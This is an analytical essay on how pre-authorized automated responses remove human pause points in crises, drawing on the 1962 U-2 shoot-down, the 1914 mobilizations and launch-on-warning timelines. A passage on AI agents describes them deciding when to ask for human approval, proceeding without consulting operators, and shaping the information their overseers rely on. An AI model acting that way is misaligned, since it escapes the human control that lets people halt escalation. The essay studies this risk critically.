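# Pre-authorized automated responses and the loss of pause points in crises

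## What is a pre-authorized response, and where can it be paused?

A pre-authorized response is an action that someone with authority approves before a crisis. Subordinates or machines then carry it out when a stated condition is met, without a new decision. Armies, nuclear forces, stock exchanges and network defenders use these responses chiefly because they are fast, but whoever approves them has to guess at the circumstances. Militaries now want to hand more of them to software, including AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. The worry is that this removes the moments when a person could look at the situation and call off the next step.

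### A reprisal that did not happen

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy formed a committee of advisers, the ExComm, to deal with the Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On October 23 the group agreed on what to do if air defenses in Cuba hit one of the U-2 spy planes photographing the missile sites. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) records the plan. Kennedy would be told immediately, and if there was "clear indication" of hostile action, his advisers expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft missile site most likely to have fired. If Kennedy was unavailable, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara could make the decision, provided the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that eight attack aircraft were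 on alert and could destroy the anti-aircraft sites within two hours, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*.

The other Chiefs had agreed on a slower rule that same morning, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JSC meetings, October 23*. They would keep flying after a first loss, and only after a second would they consider whether the loss rate was acceptable. If it was not, they would attack all the anti-aircraft missile sites.

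Four days later, Soviet missiles brought down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. According to History News Network's *October 27, 1962*, Taylor urged an air attack on the site the next day and reminded Kennedy of what he had agreed to. Kennedy postponed the decision. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that he ordered the next day's reconnaissance flights to go without fighter escort. He would decide how to return fire once he knew whether the shooting had continued and how Moscow had replied to an offer sent through U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general. By nine that evening, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he planned to bomb the anti-aircraft sites if the planes came under fire again and he had the results of U Thant's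 talks. The next morning, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, and the decision was no longer needed.

Kennedy's military advisers were divided over the reprisal he was holding off on. When Taylor asked the other Chiefs that evening whether to take out a site, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said no, because it would invite retaliation for little gain. General Earle Wheeler of the Army feared that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles. Taylor answered that if retaliation had been wise on the 23rd, it should be just as wise on the 27th, though the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* remarks that he had misremembered the Chiefs' earlier position. The same officers were recommending a full-scale air attack on Cuba by Monday the 29th, so they objected to the small reprisal the plan prescribed rather than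 to the use of force.

### The parts of the plan

Any plan for a pre-authorized response has a trigger, evidence that the trigger has occurred, an action, someone with authority over it, and a means of recall. It helps to consider these parts separately, because a plan can be sound in one and fail in another.

The trigger is the condition that sets off the response, here the loss of a U-2 to hostile action. The evidence is the information people or sensors have about whether that condition has been met. On October 27, the evidence was at first only that a plane was overdue. At 14:03 an officer told McNamara and the Chiefs that it was 30 to 40 minutes late. By early evening they had an intercepted message saying that the Cubans had recovered the wreckage and the body.

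Although that was good evidence that the trigger had been met, it did not reliably show that the other side's leaders had decided to escalate, which the trigger was supposed to indicate. A lower-ranking Soviet general gave the order to fire after he failed to reach the Soviet commander in Cuba, according to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), a guest post on a blog about naval code-breaking. The next day the Soviet defense minister rebuked that commander, General Issa Pliyev, in a message that used code names for both men. Malinovsky (1962), *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, called the shoot-down "too hasty" because an agreement had been emerging. A rule triggered by the loss of the plane would have responded to a decision that Moscow had not made.

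The action was one air strike on one site, though the ExComm expected to strike all the anti-aircraft missiles if attacks continued. Authority stayed with Kennedy. The clause about McNamara is an example of predelegation, which means giving a subordinate or a machine, before a crisis, authority that normally belongs to someone more senior. Strictly speaking, the ExComm had approved only a recommendation in advance, and the plan fell just short of a pre-authorized response because the president or his deputy still had to approve the strike.

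A means of recall is any way to cancel an action after it has begun. Pilots can turn back if a radio order reaches them. The missiles that hit Anderson's plane could not be recalled, and Moscow could only withdraw the authority to fire more. A further telegram from Malinovsky (1962) on October 28 mentions an order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles and also tells Pliyev to keep his fighters on the ground.

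### What a pause point needs

A pause point is a moment in a crisis when a person with authority can still learn what is happening and halt, change or reverse the next step. It requires time, information, authority to stop, and an action that can still be stopped, all at once. The Soviet general who fired on the U-2 had a live radar track and a missile he could have withheld, but the plane was about to leave with its photographs and he had no commander on the line. An officer who must judge whether a nuclear warning is false may have a few minutes and the authority to report his judgment, but almost no way to check it.

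The timing of the 1962 shoot-down shows how much a slow reporting channel can contribute to a pause. Malinovsky (1962), reporting to Khrushchev, put the shoot-down at 18:20 Moscow time, or 11:20 in Washington. If a machine had registered the loss at once and sent the eight alert aircraft, by Taylor's estimate they would have destroyed the site by about 13:20 Washington time at the latest. That was some forty minutes before McNamara and the Chiefs heard that a plane was late. Kennedy would have learned of the strike and the loss together, without any official having overruled him.

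Pauses also differ in where they come from. Some are procedural, meaning that a rule requires someone's approval, as it required Kennedy's. A procedural pause needs no hardware, so a government can abolish it by changing the rule. Other pauses are physical, because people, vehicles and weapons take time to prepare and travel. In July 1914, armies needed days to assemble by rail. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Donald Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to a paper in The Forge, an Australian defense publication. The time needed to mount the strike gave him a chance to cancel it. Faster weapons shorten physical pauses, whether or not anyone intends it.

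A pause by communication exists when a government can reach its adversary, or a go-between, before the next step. Kennedy's delay made sense largely because U Thant was carrying messages and Kennedy could wait for a reply. The kinds of pause depend on each other. If a state automates away its own approval step, its response may run before a hotline call connects, even if the hotline works perfectly.

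### In the loop, on the loop, and how steps connect

Military writers describe the human's role by its place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. A fully autonomous system acts with nobody in a position to approve or stop it.

In the U-2 plan as the ExComm wrote it, with a human in the loop, the aircraft would not strike unless the White House ordered it. With a human on the loop, they would take off when the evidence came in and destroy the site unless the White House stopped them. Kennedy could stop the attack in both versions, but the default is different, and defaults matter most when the people in charge are exhausted, divided or out of reach, as they often are in a crisis. Under full autonomy, only his wishes when he approved the plan would have mattered,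 even if he had changed his mind by October 27.

American policy draws similar lines. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) governs autonomy in weapons and aims, among other things, to minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate these categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that readers of the directive still picture a drone or a missile, even though software that assigns targets to many drones can meet the same test of autonomy. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and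 review it every year after that.

Responses set off other responses, so a person's place in the control loop of a single weapon does not determine how far a crisis runs. Two steps are tightly coupled when one follows the other so closely that there is no time to intervene. In the market crash of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales faster than any person could follow. One step can still lead to another when there is time to intervene. On the afternoon of October 27, 1962, McNamara described to the ExComm a sequence that began with 500 sorties against Cuba on the first day and an invasion that had become almost inevitable. The Soviets might then attack Turkey, where the United States kept missiles, and the United States would, at a minimum, attack the Soviet Black Sea fleet. He wanted to make every effort to stop the sequence at Turkey.

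If McNamara's chain had run to the end, it would have been inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that no side intended but that results from deliberate acts. This is different from an accident, in which a device fails or someone presses the wrong button. Every link in the chain was an order that a competent official might give for a reason. Preventing malfunctions therefore does not prevent inadvertent escalation, which can happen even when every machine works as designed.

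### A fixed rule and an agent with an instruction

A fixed rule triggers a response whenever its condition is met, and only then. Someone writes the condition down beforehand, so a commander or a lawyer can read it and see where the rule will pause for a human decision. The weakness of a fixed rule is that nothing outside the condition affects the response. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev made two offers to remove the missiles, on different terms, between October 23 and the loss of an American U-2. A rule triggered only by the downing of a U-2 would have run regardless of those offers.

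An AI agent built on a large language model takes an instruction in ordinary words, breaks it into smaller goals, picks which sensors or records to consult, and revises the plan as results come in. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, writes that older systems ask for human input at thresholds set by programmers or training, while an agent decides when to ask. In one of the paper's examples, an agent remembers that tree shade once altered the color of an enemy vehicle. It may then proceed at a lower level of confidence, or send another sensor to look, without going back to the operator. Davidovic argues that writing a checkpoint into the software does not fully solve this problem, because a language model still interprets what the checkpoint requires.

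Such an agent, given the ExComm's phrase "clear indication" of hostile action, might have done better than the fixed rule. It could have weighed Khrushchev's letters, noticed that the shot did not fit them, and held back or asked. Kennedy was also interpreting a standing plan when he declined to follow it. But most of the American reconnaissance planes over Cuba came under fire that day, and the agent could as easily have read this as a pattern and struck more sites. Nobody could have said on the 23rd which it would do. A fixed rule may contain too few pause points, but anyone can read the rule and count them. With an agent, their number and place depend on how it reads the situation, and because its memory changes, it may treat two situations differently even when they look alike to an observer.

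An agent can also weaken a pause that formally remains in place. Davidovic's main concern is data fusion, the merging of reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield. If an agent composes that picture, the person who approves the strike has the time and authority to decide and can still stop the strike, but lacks independent information. In Davidovic's view, live supervision would not fix this because the agent processes too much for a person to follow, so oversight would need another AI tool, which would also interpret the data. The paper leaves open whether having people oversee that tool would be enough.

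This argument is based on how such agents work, not on any trial of a fielded system, and Davidovic grants that it is unclear how far militaries have taken these uses. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

### Lost time or bad choices?

The disputed claim is that delegation removes pause points and, with them, chances to de-escalate. The most serious version concerns the start of a war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that automated self-defense could in effect delegate the opening of hostilities to a machine, for example when uncrewed undersea or aerial vehicles from two sides react to each other, or when a system responds to a cyberattack by itself. They distinguish this from software that only advises and leaves the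 final decision to humans, but warn that people tend to defer to a computer's recommendations.

The rival view is that wars come from choices, and that extra hours make little difference to leaders who do not want to use them. In this view, Kennedy's restraint mattered in 1962 and the slack in the plan was incidental, because a president set on bombing the site would have bombed it. The Forge's account of February 10, 2018 offers some support. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had come from Syria and then bombed the drone's air base. Syrian missiles downed an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defenses near Damascus. Israeli leaders, not a machine, decided to retaliate, and the exchange ended only when Russia stepped in.

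Automation may calm a crisis. The Forge reports that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found, through war games and surveys, that militaries tend to retaliate less harshly for a lost drone than for a lost crewed plane. The Forge, however, argues that when losses matter less, both sides are tempted to take more risks. Lin-Greenberg's finding is about what a government wants to do after a loss, so it does not cover cases where the government has already handed the response to a machine and its preferences no longer affect what happens.

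The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits both views, because Kennedy wanted to wait and the plan allowed him to. Distinguishing between the views requires cases where leaders wanted to stop but could not, or had time to wait but went ahead anyway. Historians have found both kinds of case in July 1914.

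## Did mobilization timetables take the decision out of statesmen's hands in 1914?

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German backing, sent it an ultimatum on July 23. Russia supported Serbia, France was Russia's ally, and Britain had looser ties to France and Russia. By August 4, Germany was at war with Russia, France, Belgium and Britain.

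Barbara Tuchman argued in *The Guns of August* (1962) that heads of state tried to back away at the end but military schedules forced them on. Kennedy read the book in the months before the missile crisis. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's reading mistaken but valuable in 1962. The idea is usually called "war by timetable", after the title of A. J. P. Taylor's 1969 book. If Tuchman and Taylor are right, July 1914 is a clear case of leaders who wanted to stop and could not.

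### What the trains had to do

In peacetime a European army kept only part of its strength in uniform. To mobilize, it called up reservists, men who had finished their service and gone home. They reported to depots, collected uniforms and rifles, and joined their units, while officers requisitioned horses. Trains then carried the units to assembly areas near a frontier. Van Evera (1984) writes in *The Cult of the Offensive* that this system let armies multiply their strength in two weeks.

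According to Tuchman, a single German army corps, one of about forty, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and another 140 trains for its supplies. All the corps shared the same lines, cars and unloading platforms, so staff officers wrote one timetable for the whole network. A car sent to the wrong frontier would be missing when the next unit needed it, and men might reach a station days before their guns and food. Generals could halt such a movement with some confusion, but they needed a second timetable to redirect it, and a staff took months to prepare one.

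Mobilizing did not oblige an army to attack. The French and Russian armies could assemble behind their own frontiers and wait. On July 30 the French government ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometers from the German border.

German planners had left themselves no such option. They expected to fight France and Russia together and knew Russia would take longer to assemble its army. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until the end of 1905, wanted to send most of the army through Belgium and the Netherlands, defeat France, and then turn on Russia. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, decided to leave the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could keep trading through it. That forced the advance into a narrower corridor past the Belgian fortress of Liège, a railway junction whose bridges and tunnels the Belgians could destroy. 1914-1918-online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig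 von* (2016) explains that the change required a surprise raid on Liège and left no room for political solutions.

The German raid on Liège had to begin as soon as Germany mobilized. Moltke wrote before the war that it would work only if German troops arrived before the Belgians had fortified the ground between the forts. Belgium would begin that work as soon as it mobilized, and it would mobilize if Germany did. Van Evera concludes that Germany had no plan for mobilizing without attacking.

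The attack on Liège was therefore a pre-authorized response, triggered by Germany's own mobilization order. The last scheduled pause point came when Kaiser Wilhelm II signed that order. But the General Staff had kept the planned attack so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it, and the Kaiser may not have known either. Both men had the authority to stop at that point, but at least one of them did not know that the order would trigger an attack.

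### From precautions to general mobilization

Russia's ministers met on July 24 and 25 and resolved to stand by Serbia even if it meant war. They approved measures short of mobilization, under which officers brought troops back from summer camps, put frontier fortresses on alert and prepared for a faster call-up. The orders went out by telegram between 4 p.m. on July 25 and 3:30 a.m. on July 26. Tsar Nicholas II could have reversed them fairly easily, because the mass of reservists was still at home, but he would have given up a head start. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, believed that Germany could call up many of its reservists quietly by personal notice. Russian generals also remembered failing to notice in 1912 when Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized in Galicia, its province on the Russian border.

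Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, debate how much these early measures mattered. Marc Trachtenberg argues there that the Russians must have known the measures were risky, since they tried to hide them. Reports still reached Berlin early on July 26, and by the next afternoon German intelligence officers had concluded that the preparations were real.

On July 28 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia announced that it would mobilize the next day, but only against Austria-Hungary, because Sazonov wanted to give a limited warning. The generals then told him that they had no plan for a partial mobilization. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, said that starting one would throw the railways into confusion and make a general mobilization impossible.

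Van Evera has little direct evidence of why the staff had never drawn up a partial plan. He infers that the generals expected Germany to join any war against Austria-Hungary, considered a partial mobilization dangerous, and did not want to give civilians a plan they might use. The generals may have exaggerated the difficulty for the same reason.

Nicholas could still stop general mobilization at this point, and he did so for one night. On July 29 he signed the order, and by the evening clerks at the central telegraph office in St. Petersburg were ready to send it. Then his cousin, the Kaiser, telegraphed that he was trying to mediate. Nicholas cancelled the general order by telephone and allowed only the partial mobilization to go ahead.

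In Berlin, the generals were pressing for measures of their own. Moltke warned Bethmann in a memorandum, which historians date to July 28 or 29, that Germany's military position was worsening "from day to day" and that the consequences could be disastrous if its opponents went on preparing at their leisure. Bethmann could refuse him, and for the moment he did. On the 29th he learned of Russia's partial mobilization, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that Britain would probably join a continental war. At three the next morning Bethmann telegraphed Vienna to demand that Austria accept a negotiated solution.

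Moltke undercut him the same day by urging Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia, arguing that every hour of delay gave Russia a lead. The Austrian foreign minister, who had heard from both men, reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin.

Nicholas cancelled an order for general mobilization by telephone on the night of July 29, but Sazonov persuaded him to reissue it the next afternoon, and the telegrams went out at six. According to the Russian foreign ministry's daily record, Yanushkevich had told Sazonov that once he had the order he would smash his telephone and make himself impossible to find, so that nobody could cancel it again.

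General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his government that once Germany began to prepare, France would lose "ten to twelve miles" of territory for each day it waited to call up its reservists. The government made him wait anyway, because it wanted the British and the French public to see Germany as the aggressor. It ordered full mobilization only on the afternoon of August 1, after Germany had sent ultimatums to Russia and France.

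Reliable news of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin shortly before noon on July 31. At one o'clock the German government ordered the preliminary stage of its own mobilization, and it then gave Russia twelve hours to stop. Tsar Nicholas replied to the Kaiser that it was technically impossible to halt the preparations, but promised that his troops would take no provocative action while talks over Serbia continued. He seems to have thought that a mobilized army could stand and wait. The German General Staff saw a waiting Russian army as the danger, because its whole plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready.

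### The Kaiser asks for a different war

Wilhelm signed the mobilization order at about five in the afternoon on August 1. The order, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, named August 2 as the first day of mobilization. Moltke had barely left the palace when a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Lichnowsky understood Grey to be suggesting that Britain would stay neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France.

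The Kaiser had Moltke brought back and told him they could now march the whole army to the east. Moltke said this was impossible because the deployment of millions of men "cannot be improvised", and if the Kaiser insisted he would get a disorganized mob without supplies. Wilhelm answered that Moltke's uncle, who had commanded the armies that defeated Austria and France a generation earlier, would have given him a different answer.

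They compromised by agreeing that the trains would run west as planned and that the staff could move part of the army east once it had assembled. Bethmann insisted that in the meantime no German soldier should enter Luxembourg, because that would wreck the British offer. Moltke objected that his plan needed Luxembourg's railways. The Kaiser overruled him and had an aide telephone the division at Trier, near the border, and order it to halt.

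The order came slightly too late for one company, which had already crossed the border and occupied a small railway station. According to Tuchman, a second party drove up half an hour later and told the first that there had been a mistake.

Wilhelm meanwhile telegraphed King George V that for technical reasons he could no longer countermand a mobilization on two fronts, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. The king replied late that evening that there must have been some misunderstanding about a friendly conversation between Grey and Lichnowsky. Wilhelm sent for Moltke again and told him he could now do as he liked. German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

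The fullest account of this scene is Moltke's own. He wrote it in November 1914, after losing his command, and his widow published it in 1922, when Germans were arguing about who was to blame for the war. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, calls her edition thoroughly unreliable because she selected and altered the papers. Other officers present also left accounts, so the outline is fairly reliable, but the dialogue may well be polished.

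Moltke said that the bulk of the German army could not be sent east, but he lacked a timetable for this on August 1 because he had chosen to discontinue it. The General Staff had kept such a plan and revised it every year until April 1913. Moltke let it lapse because he was convinced that France would join any war between Germany and Russia.

General Hermann von Staab, who ran the General Staff's railway section, took Moltke's answer as an insult to his office. After the war he published a book to prove that, if notified on August 1, he could have put four of the seven German armies in the east by August 15 and left three to defend the west. Van Evera notes that many observers think the soldiers exaggerated the difficulty. I would treat Staab's claim with caution, because he was defending his own reputation and had ten years to work out the charts. His book is good evidence that the trains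 could have run, but much weaker evidence that the armies would have had a usable campaign plan when they arrived.

The halt took effect within hours, even though it went against the plan, but the turn to the east never started. The Kaiser wanted a smaller war that evening rather than peace, and his army had no plan for such a war. Germany declared war on Russia at about seven o'clock, while he still believed in the British offer.

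### Timetables, beliefs and preferences

Leaders stopped or waited too often in the last week before the war for Tuchman's account to be entirely right. Nicholas cancelled general mobilization for a day, Bethmann held off his generals, and the French cabinet held off Joffre. Each time, military leaders warned of the dangers of delay and political leaders chose to delay anyway. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Berlin's civilian leaders deliberately waited for Russia to mobilize first, so that they could blame Russia at home and improve the odds of British neutrality. If Fischer was right, they put political aims ahead of the mobilization schedule when it was supposed to have left them no choice.

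The evidence supports a narrower claim, that mobilization planning limited the options open to statesmen. Sazonov wanted a partial mobilization and the Kaiser wanted an eastern one, but neither man's general staff had a plan ready for it. Mombauer, who puts much of the blame for the war on Moltke, also finds that the lack of alternative deployment plans significantly reduced Germany's political and military options at the end of July.

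Van Evera argues that the plans were rigid because European leaders wrongly believed that the attacker had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways in fact favored the defender. But if a small lead in numbers could win a war, as leaders believed, then a day's delay was dangerous, a partial mobilization left a frontier open, and it made sense to seize Liège before the Belgians were ready. Planners wrote only the options that seemed prudent under that belief. Van Evera argues that if they had understood the strength of the defense, they would have been drawn to flexible plans for a single front.

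Van Evera calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure". Governments detected most of each other's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so going first could gain a country two to four days at most. Some soldiers were also calmer than Joffre. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, at one point thought Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

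Evidence in Trachtenberg's essay complicates this explanation. The essay cites research by the historian Stig Förster showing that Moltke had expected a long and exhausting war with France as early as 1905, and that some General Staff studies had concluded that the French army could not be encircled. So Moltke, who was in charge of the plan, did not expect an easy victory from attacking. His belief that waiting would make things worse was enough to make him press for speed.

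Trachtenberg disputes the idea that military pressures caught politicians off guard because they did not understand them. He argues that the Russians, like everyone else, knew that a German response could escalate the crisis very quickly. The head of the Russian army's mobilization section later wrote that the war was already settled after the decisions of July 24, and that the telegrams between the governments were theater. Trachtenberg finds this too extreme, but it suggests that the mobilization chief was not taken by surprise.

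Van Evera reads the same leaders differently. In his account, the British did not realize that German mobilization meant war, and Sazonov's talks with German officials left him with the impression that it did not mean war. The two views can be reconciled, because leaders could know that mobilizing was dangerous without knowing that the German plan allowed almost no time between the order and the first attack. Bethmann said that Germany would have to strike immediately if Russia mobilized, yet he had not heard of the Liège raid.

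Trachtenberg accepts as largely correct the argument that Russia's general mobilization kept diplomacy from running its course. Bethmann was pressing Vienna, and on July 31 Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. But Trachtenberg points out that these efforts were under way only because war had become a real prospect. Until July 29 Bethmann had thought that Russia was bluffing. Military measures changed his mind, and further measures then left him no time to act. If Russia had mobilized more slowly, the diplomats might have had more time to negotiate but felt less pressure to do so.

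Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker think the focus on sequence is misplaced. In Jervis and colleagues' summary, Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because 1914 might be its last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. On this view, France and Russia mobilized because they correctly saw that war was coming within days, and an extra week would have changed nothing. Schuker reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the French and Russian enthusiasts for an early war were mostly soldiers with little political power.

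Considerable evidence supports them. The German foreign secretary later recalled that in May 1914 Moltke asked him to conduct a policy aimed at provoking a war soon. Bethmann admitted during the war that it had been "in a certain sense" preventive. Trachtenberg replies that French generals said much the same things, and that on August 6 the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared Germany might accept American mediation. But the fighting had already begun by then, so this is weaker evidence of what Poincaré would have done in July.

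Bethmann's telegram to Vienna is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Copeland's view. Jarausch (1969), in *The illusion of limited war*, sees the chancellor as a gambler who backed a local war in the Balkans, accepted the risk of a continental one, and lost when Russia ordered general mobilization. Van Evera thinks that German leaders probably preferred peace to a war against Britain, France and Russia together, but would have welcomed one against France and Russia alone. That fits Bethmann's change of course on the night he heard Grey's warning. It also means that time mattered to him mainly as a chance to find out whether Britain would fight.

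Historians are unlikely to settle this question. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes more than a century of debate in which each consensus was short-lived.

### The armies that went home in 1913

Eighteen months earlier, the armies of Austria-Hungary and Russia had faced each other and then stood down. In the autumn of 1912, Serbia and its allies defeated the Ottoman Empire, and Serbian troops reached the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary was determined to deny Serbia the coast. It brought its units in Galicia and Bosnia closer to war strength, and Russia kept conscripts in uniform who were due to go home. The standoff lasted through the winter, and in March 1913 the two governments announced that they would reduce their forces.

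In November 1912 the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, wanted to mobilize part of the army against Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that this might well lead to war, and the Tsar instead kept conscripts in service past their term. This account comes from Kokovtsov's own memoirs, which present him favorably. By July 1914 the Tsar had dismissed him, and nobody of the same standing was making that argument.

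The outcomes may have differed because German leaders wanted different things at different times. *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014) discusses the meeting of December 8, 1912, often called the "war council", at which the Kaiser and his military chiefs put off a war. It also discusses the claim that the same leaders chose war in 1914. Moltke had already said at the 1912 meeting that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". But Förster found that Germany's preparations in the months after the meeting were fairly modest, which is odd if its leaders had already decided on war and merely postponed it.

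The armies' measures also differed from those of 1914. Keeping extra troops in Galicia and Russian conscripts in service for an extra winter was expensive and unpopular, but governments could do it for months and then send the men home. Neither side ordered general mobilization, so Germany had no reason to issue the order that would have sent its troops into Belgium. The German General Staff also still had its eastern plan that winter. Because both the plans and the preferences differed, the comparison cannot show which of them kept the peace. It does show that large armies can wait on a frontier without a war if assembling them does not automatically trigger an attack.

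The earlier crisis also made the later one more dangerous. Austria-Hungary's undetected build-up in Galicia had frightened the Russian command and convinced it that it had been lucky the pause ended peacefully. One Russian observer thought that this memory contributed to the command's unwillingness to delay mobilization in 1914.

The mobilization plans of 1914 narrowed leaders' choices because they offered few partial or reversible options, but leaders still made the decision. The plans explain the size of the war better than its outbreak. Van Evera thinks Germany had apparently decided to attack before it knew of Russia's general mobilization. If so, a Russian plan for partial mobilization might not have kept the peace. A German plan for war in the east alone could have mattered more, because Germany could then have fought Russia without invading Belgium and France, and the war might have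 stayed in Eastern Europe. Moltke had given up that option in peacetime, sixteen months before the Kaiser asked for it.

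## What did people do with the minutes that launch on warning left them?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. A missile fired from the other side of the world arrives in about half an hour, so a president who wants to launch on warning has to find out what is happening, take advice and decide in less time than that. Nobody can call a nuclear missile back after launch, whereas in August 1914 the Kaiser's aide could halt a division by telephone after it had begun to move.

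American officials have used the term "launch under attack" inconsistently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it exactly as they defined launch on warning: a launch between the detection of an attack and the first impact. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used the term more narrowly, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a group that obtains and publishes declassified records. Some of its commanders had authority to fire without the president, and for them launch under attack meant waiting until they had confirmation of an attack. The alternative to both is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, a decision that a government can take days to make.

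Like Kennedy's U-2 plan, launch on warning requires a human decision. Officers choose the targets and write the options in advance, but the crews cannot fire until the president approves. According to Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave military commanders launch authority in advance, and the government rolled this back at the end of the Cold War. Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the American land-based missile, became a persistent critic of launch on warning.

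### Counting back from impact

Warning comes from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, or from ground radars. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks (NORAD) then informs the president, who alone can order a launch.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes three of the checks that come first. Analysts interpret the data and consider whether an attack makes sense in the current international situation. Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must both report the event. Officers then hold a conference to compare independent sources.

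If the warning survives these checks, the president joins a conference and hears the options from the head of Strategic Command, which now controls the nuclear forces. Blair gives these times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Flight of a missile from the other side of the world | 30 minutes |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine closer in | 15 minutes |
| Briefing of the president in some high-threat situations | as little as 30 seconds |
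| Checking the president's identity code | a few seconds |
| Writing and sending the launch order | about 2 minutes |
| Minuteman crews' checklist | a little over 1 minute |
| Launch of up to 400 Minutemen | under 5 minutes from the president's order |

The missiles also have to climb clear of the incoming warheads. A 1975 study by the RAND research institute estimated that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If missiles were on the way from Russia, the president would therefore have to decide by about the twenty-third minute.

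But the conference cannot start at minute zero. The radar network that the United States built in the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' warning, because radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon. If officers wait for radar to confirm what the satellites report, they use up half the flight. The launch takes another seven minutes, which leaves about eight for the conference, the briefing and the decision.

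Published estimates are close to that figure or below it. In The Japan Times in 2017, Blair estimated that the president would have ten minutes at most. Early in 2018, he put it at six minutes or less in some situations. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. The estimates differ mainly because nobody outside the system knows how long the assessment would take.

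Missiles launched from submarines leave much less time. If the flight takes fifteen minutes, the same subtraction leaves eight for everything from detection to decision. In one scenario of a 1981 study for the Reagan administration, warheads began to hit command and communications systems 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. The study found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to get a launch order out in that time.

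The president may also have to decide with little advice. Blair reports that in exercises, and in real incidents involving missile launches by North Korea and other countries, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left only the president and the head of Strategic Command.

### Why planners wanted the option

By the late 1960s American officials expected the Soviet Union to build missiles accurate enough to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos, although the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies disagreed about when. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the American arms control delegation, saw three options. The United States could build a force able to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis but accepted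 that the government might be forced into it.

Harold Brown, who later became Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, saw the option to launch on warning as a deterrent. Attacking silos that might be empty when the warheads arrived would be a poor gamble for the Soviets. For this argument to hold, they only had to think that the United States might launch on warning. In a White House meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep the Soviets unsure whether it would. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that looking irrational on this point did the United States no harm. RAND's analysts recommended building the capability and never announcing it.

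Command posts were a second worry, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order them to fire. Confidence in the communications network was low throughout the 1970s. The fear of losing contact gives a president a reason to hurry even when most of the weapons would survive an attack.

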